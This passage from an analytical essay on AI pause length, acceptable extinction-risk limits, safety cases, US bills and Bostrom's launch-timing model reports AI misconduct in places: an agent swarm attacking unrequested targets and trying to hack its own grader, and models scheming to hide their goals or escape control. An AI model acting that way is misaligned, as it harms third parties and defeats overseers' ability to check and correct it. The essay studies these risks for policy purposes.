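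| PauseAI | Deliberately unfixed | The risk is already high and the deadline unknown | Broad consensus that developers can build safely |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No time limit | Current techniques would cause extinction | A solution to the safety problem |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Alignment is hard, and so is confidence in it | A record of solved alignment problems, consensus and strong controls |
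| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Ten years | Time for alignment research and for society to prepare | Near-certainty that the AIs are aligned |
| Amodei, September 2026 | An extra year or two, by slowing and not halting | Researchers can learn a great deal from current models | No single end; outside evaluators confirm that models are safe |
| Lifland, December 2026 | Many years | High confidence is more than a year or two away | High confidence that developers can build safely |

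The lengths in the table do not all measure the same thing. The open letter asks for a six-month halt in training. *AI 2040* would postpone superintelligence by ten years, but companies would keep training stronger models for much of that time, under a ceiling that rises by agreement. Amodei's year or two is extra time before models reach critical levels of capability. A six-month halt in training could postpone superintelligence by less than six months if companies spent the pause improving their algorithms.

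### What keeps a pause from being too long

Nearly all these reasons support a longer pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2040*, also gives four reasons why the delay cannot be too long.

First, agreements break down over time. The main American and Russian nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades, but by Alexander's count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the two governments to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two. They must also plan for cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving everywhere, and within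 a few decades a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI. Finally, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the pause. If this were the only concern, Alexander thinks the delay could be somewhat longer, lasting decades but not centuries.

Together these considerations give an upper limit, which few other advocates try to set. But the limit depends mostly on how long an agreement can last. In the scenario, humans eventually hand aligned AIs control of the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear weapons, and the risks of going slowly shrink. Alexander says that if those AIs need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, they should have until 2100. A stronger treaty would therefore justify a longer wait, even if nobody changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

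Alexander also shows why a published figure can be poor evidence of its authors' reasoning. He says that the intelligence explosion in *AI 2040* starts soon after the handover partly for "narrative flow", and that the team took the most distant parts of the future out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. Scher and colleagues say their draft tries to balance political viability against effectiveness, and admit that it may not strike the best balance. PauseAI expects its lobbying to have only "vaguely directional effects" because politicians will compromise. Advocates who expect compromise have a reason to ask for more than they would settle for, but wanting a hearing now is a reason to ask for less.

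The same caution applies to company heads. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. If he thought a ten-year pause was ideal but impossible, he might still propose something shorter, and his essays would look much the same. The proposals therefore show what people are willing to ask for in public. They are better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive than of how long a delay anyone would choose if any length were feasible.

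### A year or two against many years

Two developments convinced Amodei that it was time to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. The swarm had also tried to hack the program grading its work. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. If that is the critical level of capability he has in mind, an extra year or two would at least double the time available.

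He wrote "even an extra year or two", so he was arguing that a modest delay would do a lot of good. He left open whether a longer one would do more. Part of the apparent gap between his figure and Lifland's comes from treating his example as the length of pause he was asking for. The rest comes from three disagreements.

The largest disagreement is over how quickly alignment research can progress. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if they use AI to speed up the work, and he calls the companies' plans for doing so nebulous. Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if companies were far more careful than they are now. But they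 worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, that stronger systems are more dangerous to build, and that nobody may be able to trust either kind with the job. In Alexander's account of *AI 2040*, the two governments respond to that worry by holding AI at about the level of the best human experts, keeping it inside secured data centres and having it work on alignment for years.

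The proposals are less clear about how small the remaining risk must be. Amodei and Lifland both say "very small", but neither gives a number in these essays. At the running example's 20 percent rate of progress, two years of waiting reduce the risk from 20 percent to 13.4 percent, which few people would call a great reduction. If the risk fell at a rate of 70 percent a year instead, two years would bring it down to about 5 percent, and Amodei could fairly say that the extra time had greatly reduced it. Lifland could agree with him entirely about the science and still want more than four years if "very small" means 1 percent, or seven and a half if it means 0.1 percent.

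Lifland and Amodei also differ about China. Lifland argues that the United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he admits that Amodei never says so. That reading is open to doubt, because global coordination is the third step of the September plan, and Amodei wants the United States to attempt it, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments too.

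The available estimates of the lead support Lifland's view. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the running example, the risk after a six-month wait is still 18.1 percent. To reach 5 percent in that time, it would have to fall at a continuous rate of 277 percent a year.

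Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes the advantage as a "substantial lead in compute", the processing power that developers need for frontier models. A lead in compute does not translate directly into a number of months that a country could pause and still stay ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what leading in AI means, on which capabilities, by how much or for how long. Without those answers, nobody can say whether the lead would allow even one extra year of delay.

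The speed of research and the length of the lead are hard to establish, but they are questions of fact, so evidence could bring the two sides closer. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's advice also depends on the facts. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The length of the lead, rather than his estimate of how long alignment takes, would then determine the delay.

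Better measurements would not settle other parts of the dispute, which are about what losses are acceptable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean losing the American technological lead and forgoing benefits of AI, but judge it worthwhile. Amodei treats letting authoritarian states build AI first as something that "we must not allow". He also feels the harm of waiting personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Someone could accept every forecast in Lifland's essay and still side with Amodei by giving more weight to those losses.

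### An exit condition instead of a date

Advocates accused of vagueness for refusing to name a length can fairly reply that nobody knows how fast safety research will go, so any date will probably be wrong. A condition for ending the pause adjusts to what researchers learn. Suppose a government in the running example wants the risk down to 1 percent and legislates a fifteen-year pause because it expects the risk to fall at 20 percent a year. If the true rate is 10 percent, the pause ends with the risk still at 4.5 percent. If the true rate is 40 percent, the pause lasts seven and a half years longer than necessary. Ending the pause when the risk reaches 1 percent avoids both mistakes, provided that somebody can measure the risk.

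PauseAI also warns that if a pause ends on a set date, developers could immediately train far stronger models, even if they hadn't learned to make such models safe. Chip performance for the price might keep doubling every two and a half years during the pause, a 16-fold gain after ten years and a 256-fold gain after twenty. Less careful companies would also have had time to catch up. Under an exit condition, nobody trains those models until developers can show that the result will be safe. PauseAI would also pause the relevant hardware improvements.

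This reply works well against a demand for a calendar date but less well against the indeterminacy critique, because the length of the pause now depends on how strict the condition is. PauseAI describes two conditions on the same page, a broad consensus about safety and the ability to build "provably safe" AI, and developers might meet one decades before the other.

A condition also has to outlast the problem it guards against, which is difficult in practice. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, developers could match today's results with about one 59,000th of the computing power, and inspectors would have to monitor correspondingly smaller clusters of chips. The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips. Carlsmith considers research on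 algorithms much harder to monitor than access to chips, and doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades, since new leaders could withdraw their country from the agreement. He would have governments adjust the safety standard if unapproved projects were catching up. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

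So a condition that sounds absolute may be weighed against other concerns once enforcement starts to fail. The pause could also continue after the condition is met. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would impose an indefinite ban in practice, and points to other bans that governments may never lift unless they become unenforceable. PauseAI proposes to address this by stating the conditions for resuming clearly in advance. That would help, but a later government could still choose to keep the ban.

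### Whether knowing the direction is enough

Defenders of precaution can also say that nobody needs to know the right length for a pause yet. If the world is developing AI much faster than any defensible speed, slowing down is right whether the ideal delay is three years or thirty. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, takes roughly this view. Reed reports that Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years and gives "now" as his useful answer to when governments should slow the race.

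In Carlsmith's version of the argument, each year of delay needs to lower the risk of misalignment by only 0.1 to 1 percentage points to outweigh the background rates of death and disaster he assumes. He thinks that is easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". A government can accept this without knowing safety productivity exactly. For the risk in the running example to fall by 0.1 points in the first year, it would need to decline at a rate of only half a percent a year.

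The argument can also start from a low risk. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Gloor (2024) estimates the risk of AI ruin at 70 percent but argues from 5 percent, to answer critics who think only near-certain disaster could justify a pause. He says a five-year pause would clearly be good if it reduced the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent. He thinks people spend too much time arguing about how high the risk is to begin with, when what matters is whether pausing reduces it.

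Gloor is right that a pause can be worthwhile when the risk from AI is 5 percent, but his example is a closer call than he makes it sound. At the mortality rate Carlsmith uses, 3.7 percent of people alive today would die during the five-year pause. At Carlsmith's rate for other threats to civilisation, the chance of a different catastrophe in that time would be 0.5 percent. If superintelligence would have ended both dangers, a one-point cut in AI risk outweighs the 0.5 percent risk to civilisation but falls well short of the 3.7 percent risk to individuals. Gloor mentions the preventable deaths and still judges the pause better. Someone who counted only the people now alive could accept all his figures and reject the pause.

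A direction is enough to decide the next step only if it is the same under every plausible account of the problem. Varying the numbers in the running example can test whether this holds. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether the starting risk is 5 or 20 percent and whether it falls at 10, 20 or 40 percent a year. As before, the wait ends when another year would remove less risk than other causes would add.

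| Starting risk | Rate at which it falls | Best wait, compared with individual deaths (0.75% a year) | Best wait, compared with threats to civilisation (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% a year | 9.8 years | 30.0 years |
| 20% | 20% a year | 8.4 years | 18.4 years |
| 20% | 40% a year | 5.9 years | 11.0 years |
| 5% | 10% a year | None | 16.1 years |
| 5% | 20% a year | 1.4 years | 11.5 years |
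| 5% | 40% a year | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

The reply works for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival, because the recommended wait is at least seven years in every row. That person can support a pause today without knowing which row is true. But the reply fails for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because one row has a recommended wait of zero. Whether a pause is recommended in every row therefore depends on whose interests count, as the length of the delay did.

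The calculation also assumes that everyone stops together. Carlsmith gives an example in which whether a country should slow down depends on what its rival does. The two are racing to build superintelligence, and the chance of extinction is 50 percent if the country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival is holding back, but reduces the risk by 10 points if the rival is rushing. Two advisers who agree that the world is moving much too fast could still give their government opposite advice if they expect the rival to act differently. The advice is clearest for steps that make sense whatever the rival does, such as opening negotiations or, in Carlsmith's phrase, "building the brakes" so that governments can slow down later if needed.

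Some people who worry about AI think that a badly timed push for a pause would do harm. A commenter on Gloor's post imagined campaigners trying and failing to block GPT-5. If nothing terrible then happened, the idea of a pause would be discredited before it was needed. Gloor agreed that timing matters. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors without a catastrophe, and the idea of slowing down still has support. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a slowdown on the day Amodei proposed one in September 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days earlier.

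Häggström (2026) and Amodei both want AI development to slow down, but their agreement doesn't settle how much slowing is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, though he thought the driver should stop. After Amodei committed Anthropic to a first waiting period measured in days, Häggström revised his estimate of the proposed speed from 50 to 85.

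Knowing that AI should be slowed down also doesn't settle when to speed up again. In the column for civilisation's survival, the accounts that agree today begin to disagree after seven and a half years. At that point, the best choice is to launch under the most optimistic account and to wait another twenty-two years under the most pessimistic. A government that had slowed down only because every account agreed would then need another reason to keep waiting.

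## How much assurance and how little risk the proposals require

A government that waits until developers are safe enough needs a test of "safe enough". Most of the tests that advocates and companies proposed in 2025 and 2026 are a few words long. Others are numbers, and two of the best known differ by a factor of about 30 million.

### Tests in words

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, released a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until building it has strong public support (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, who also signed, described this as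 a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

The demand for public support makes the test stricter than a pure safety test. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, found that 64 percent would either never allow superhuman AI or allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. This includes the 30 percent of all respondents who chose "never". Unless some of them change their minds, support cannot rise above about 70 percent, however good the science gets. A government could then lift the ban if it took "strong" support to mean a simple majority, but not if it took it to mean three-quarters of the public.

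| Test | Who judges | On what evidence | Could two honest assessors disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | Scientists and the public | Surveys, once somebody chooses the sample and the threshold | Yes, until somebody makes those choices |
| "High confidence" (Lifland) | Unspecified | Knowledge of how to build dangerous AI safely | Yes |
| "Very small" risk (Amodei) | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes |
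| No "unacceptable risk" (Amodei's outline for legislation) | Government | Company risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the company | Yes, even with all the same evidence |
| "Low" risk | The developer | Mostly its own tests | Yes, and the developer has a stake in the answer |

Amodei believes careful choices can make the risk "very small", but informed people disagree about this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, and considers even the best practice that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the dispute is about systems that nobody has built, and test results from current models can't settle it.

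Under Amodei's proposed legislation, the government would decide whether a frontier model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and could block its commercial release, training or internal use if it did. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but sees no way to avoid contested judgment calls, because people know so little about how to assess these risks. Even if the process set out who decides and what they must read first, two officials who followed it faithfully could disagree about whether a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

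Developers' own ratings have the same weakness, since one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Outside evaluators have not fixed this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that METR, an evaluation group that companies voluntarily give information to, made no quantitative risk estimates in its report on frontier risk.

### The bills in Congress

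By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

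Hashim and colleagues describe the power to block models in terms of danger and give no probability. Legislators rarely have the expertise to choose one, so they may reasonably leave it to a regulator. But the regulator would then have to decide how much delay or safety margin to require, which precautionary arguments leave open, with no more guidance than the legislators had. The bills would also leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still fail a state's test. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who will need some standard to audit against.

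Campaigners have focused on who sets the standard. In a 16 September 2026 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute demanded mandatory independent audits and mandatory standards that the government would write and enforce. The FRONTIER Act appears to fall short of that. The letter doesn't specify how much risk a standard should allow, so a very lax standard could meet its demands as long as it was binding.

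### One percent a month and one in 100 million a year

The AI Futures Project is unusual in proposing a numerical limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company will create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below a ceiling, for example 1 percent a month.

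The project derives this figure from a worked example and stresses that the inputs are very uncertain. In the example, AI at full speed takes a year and a half to get from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time is 75 percent. The project supposes that regulation could cut that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that comes to an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

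The arithmetic works if the 40 percent is spread over the original 18 months. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent a month for each of three companies. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month. The project also expects the danger to be concentrated late in the period, so it would set the maximum above the average.

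The 40 percent figure is a guess about what one country could achieve in a race. If China adopted similar rules, the project would have the United States respond in kind, and if China sped up, the ceiling could rise. The project calls its threshold, a 1 percent monthly risk of permanent disempowerment, "enormously high" and does not argue that people should tolerate it. It contrasts the threshold with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

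Russell starts from the level of risk that people should tolerate. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in which he said that the risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He added that it should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues from nuclear power that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

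These limits are easier to compare as annual risks:

| Limit | As stated | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example, three companies at the ceiling | 1% per company per month | 30% |
| AI Futures Project's example, one company at the ceiling | 1% per month | 11% |
| US aviation rule | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | 1 in 114,000, for an aircraft that never lands |
| Russell, from asteroids | About 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 100 million |
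| Russell, from nuclear power | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

If the government in the running example applied these annual figures to its single launch, it could launch today under a limit of 30 percent but would have to wait 84 years under a limit of one in 100 million.

The annual comparison overstates the gap in one respect, because the AI Futures Project's ceiling is for a dangerous period lasting a few years, while Russell's limit could apply for as long as the technology exists. Even so, a total risk of 40 percent is 400,000 times the one in a million that Russell's limit would allow over a century. The two positions don't contradict each other. Russell could be right about what risk is acceptable and the AI Futures Project right about what a country can achieve while racing, in which case every option open to that country is unacceptable.

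A risk limit also means little until somebody defines the event it covers. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI takeover could happen in steps. Early on, a chief executive might lose the ability to turn off the company's own data centre. A much later sign would be a billion deaths. A 1 percent limit on the early event is stricter than the same limit on the later one, because some losses of control might not lead to mass deaths, but people may find it harder to agree on when the early event has occurred. In an interview for NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable risk for each type of consequence, which would at least make the choice of event explicit.

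### Borrowing a number from another field

Russell's method takes a standard that society already accepts and applies it to AI. It looked like the method most likely to set an acceptable level of residual risk without weighing costs and benefits, but different standards, or different ways of scaling them up, give very different limits.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which isn't about AI, starts from British policy on radioactive waste, which treats a risk of killing about five people as unacceptable if it is above one in a million a year. A disaster that killed everyone would kill more than a billion times as many. Keeping expected deaths the same would mean a limit of about one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, and the paper argues for a limit far below even that, because people are averse to the largest losses. Russell starts from the standard for nuclear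 meltdowns and tightens it by a factor of only ten to a hundred. The reactor and waste standards can't be used to choose between these methods, because neither includes a judgment about how much worse extinction is than a local accident.

The comparison with asteroids avoids that problem because it requires only that AI not add noticeably to the danger humanity already faces. But how much risk this allows depends on which existing dangers count. Carlsmith assumes a background risk to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who used Carlsmith's figure as the baseline could accept far more risk from AI and still say that it added little.

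Industrial risk standards also reflect the benefits of the industry they cover. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports Russell's argument that society accepts a small risk of nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. Koch gives the accepted risk as one in a million, ten times the figure above. A government that applies the nuclear standard to AI therefore also adopts a judgment about the value of electricity.

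Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk, thought that the acceptance of a risk was inseparable from how people perceive and value it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives his example of a value system in which one person disabled for a year is worse for society than 365 people disabled for a day each. Setting a limit on extinction risk requires a similar judgment about whether losing everyone at once is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries. The paper criticizes AI safety frameworks for not adequately addressing how safe is safe enough.

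### A limit and the confidence in it

Agreeing on a risk limit doesn't settle how confident an assessor must be that a launch meets it. Suppose an assessor's best guess is that a launch carries a 1 percent risk, and the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. The launch then meets a 1 percent limit with 50 percent confidence. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that the true figure is more than ten times the best guess, the best guess must fall to 0.1 percent to meet the limit with 95 percent confidence. If the curve in the running example represents the best guess, raising the required confidence from 50 to 95 percent adds eleven and a half years to the wait.

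High confidence that a risk is small can still leave a large overall risk. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that a launch has a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, but sees a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would make the risk 50 percent. The launch meets a 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence, yet the overall chance of catastrophe is 2.6 percent. A regulator can address this by limiting the average risk across all the possibilities, weighted by their probability.

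The AI Futures Project would average the assessors' risk estimates, so a company could pass the 1 percent limit even if one assessor thinks it is far over. For example, if two assessors estimate 0.1 percent and a third estimates 2.5 percent, the equally weighted average is 0.9 percent. A government worried about irreversible mistakes might prefer to require that every assessor's estimate meet the 1 percent limit, which would be much stricter.

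Reaching a low risk by evidence alone is hard. The essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* considers scheming, in which an AI hides its own goals from its developers. It argues that there might be an 80 percent chance that scheming is not a problem, but developers might still find it very difficult to know whether this is so. Even on very optimistic assumptions, they would need further evidence 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't to get the existential risk down to 0.25 percent. By Bayes' rule, the risk before that evidence would be about 3.2 percent. For the 20 percent risk in the running example, developers would need evidence about 25 times as likely if the system is safe to reach 1 percent without waiting. To reach one in 100 million, the ratio would have to be about 25 million.

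No argument for safety is likely to be that reliable, because the argument might be wrong. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a fatal mistake, and the risk in that case is 20 percent, the overall risk is at least one in 5,000. Aviation regulators can check their calculations against a long record of flights and accidents, but assessors of existential risk can't wait for such a record, since a single failure would be irreversible.

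### Safety cases

Companies and regulators would usually present the evidence as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A developer might set the objective of keeping the model under human control, argue that the model is too weak to escape, support this with tests in which it failed to escape, and limit the scope to one model under particular safeguards. The paper suggests that developers could make this kind of case for 2024 systems. Once a model is strong enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer can no longer argue that it is too weak and must show instead that it will behave safely.

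A safety case shows that a system meets a risk objective, but somebody has to choose that objective first. Developers could write a safety case whether they had to keep the risk below 1 percent or below one in 100 million, but the stricter limit would require much more work.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. In the scheme he criticises, before a company deploys a model, it must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Outside auditors judge the argument, and if it does not persuade them, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their objections.

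One of Westover's two main objections is that dangerous deployments are not the only danger. He imagines a magic box that always detects whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, he says, blocking only the dangerous deployments would be a mistake, because thieves could steal a model that its developer had withheld. The scheme might also act too late, just as a driver who brakes only at the edge of a cliff may find the brakes weaker than expected. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and a sudden stop might leave governments too little time to coordinate.

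Westover's other main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would then be officially labeled safe. He also has a lesser worry that the scheme could pause AI for too long and let an adversary get ahead. The same rule could thus cause almost no delay or far too much, depending on the auditors.

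The objection about deployments applies only partly to some risk limits. The AI Futures Project's ceiling, for instance, covers a company's ongoing operations as well as its releases, though the project concedes that short-term assessments may miss the harm from theft. The objection about evidence is more serious because it applies to any limit that requires assessors to estimate risk. The project had earlier called such a ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime, but warned that it needs more preparation than the alternatives and is easier for a government to abuse. Westover objects to relying on such a ceiling now, before a mature science of risk assessment exists.

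In the meantime, Westover would restrict things that inspectors can check more directly. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or stop using models made after January 2026 for that purpose. The government might also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, at zero or at 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. Inspectors could enforce these rules without estimating risk, but the choice between zero and 10 percent then needs some other basis. Westover thinks that ideally a competent organisation would decide at every moment how much AI research, and of what type, was good to do, but he accepts that nobody could legislate for this.

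### Estimates of risk and tolerance of it

When asked how much risk is acceptable, people often quote an estimate of how much risk there is. Even those estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures ranging from computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01 percent to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.9 percent.

The largest body of expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question, which asked how likely future progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. Gan reports medians of 5 to 10 percent across the versions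 of the question. Scher and colleagues cite another item, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. Before a public event at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a slightly altered version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question. These models learn from human writing that includes such estimates, so their answers add little independent evidence.

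The 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example is far above the researchers' medians, but it applies to a narrower case, in which AI automates coding and then develops at full speed. The researchers' estimates had no such condition, so they could allow for futures in which development is slow, careful or unsuccessful. Someone who thought a full-speed takeoff had a one-in-three chance of happening, and saw no danger otherwise, could accept the 75 percent and still put the overall risk at 25 percent. That happens to be the figure Gan says the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The difference in conditions probably explains only part of the gap, since the project's staff are also much more worried than most researchers.

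None of these figures is a measure of how much risk a person would tolerate. Musk and Bengio have both put the risk at about 20 percent, but Bengio signed the call for a prohibition, while Musk runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has indicated he takes part because others would build it without him, so his conduct does not show that he finds a 20 percent risk acceptable either.

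Voters' priorities are just as hard to interpret. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. The poll doesn't establish the title's claim that these voters don't care, because people may rank an issue low if they think the danger is distant or that politicians can do nothing about it.

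Bryson Gillette came closer to measuring tolerance by asking about reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Fifty-eight percent of adults said ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 66 percent said possible extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 24 percent must have agreed with both. These people presumably have some idea of how much risk the benefit is worth, but asking whether a reason is good or bad doesn't measure it.

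Russell's claim that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year is partly a prediction, which he supports by comparison with other dangers. A survey could test it by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept, over a stated period, in return for a stated benefit such as a cure for most cancers. Their answers would probably depend on their age, their health, and how much they cared about what happens after they die.

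## Models that weigh deaths from delay against deaths from AI

In a February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much risk people should accept instead of asking them. He works out which launch date would best serve the interests of people alive today, measured mainly in years of life. Counting only existing people is what philosophers call a person-affecting view. It leaves out everyone who might be born later, although an AI catastrophe would prevent them from being born.

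Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease might die during the operation but will die without it, and might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. On this view, a delay that saves lives by making AI safer also means that some people die whom an earlier launch could have saved.

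### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

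If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high mainly because the assumed life expectancy, 1,400 years, is so long. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, Bostrom's break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch was also twice as good.

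### Choosing a date

A government can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom adds this option by giving people a constant hazard of death, m₀, of 2.5 percent a year before launch (one in 40) and a lower hazard, m₁, of one in 1,400 afterwards. The probability that a launch at time t kills everyone is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), the same kind of curve as in the running example. The average number of years people have left is then

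E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, which only people who survive both the wait and the launch will enjoy. Bostrom finds the date that makes the total largest:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice. The table gives most of his results. His rates of progress are yearly, so "50 percent" means the risk halves each year.

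| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
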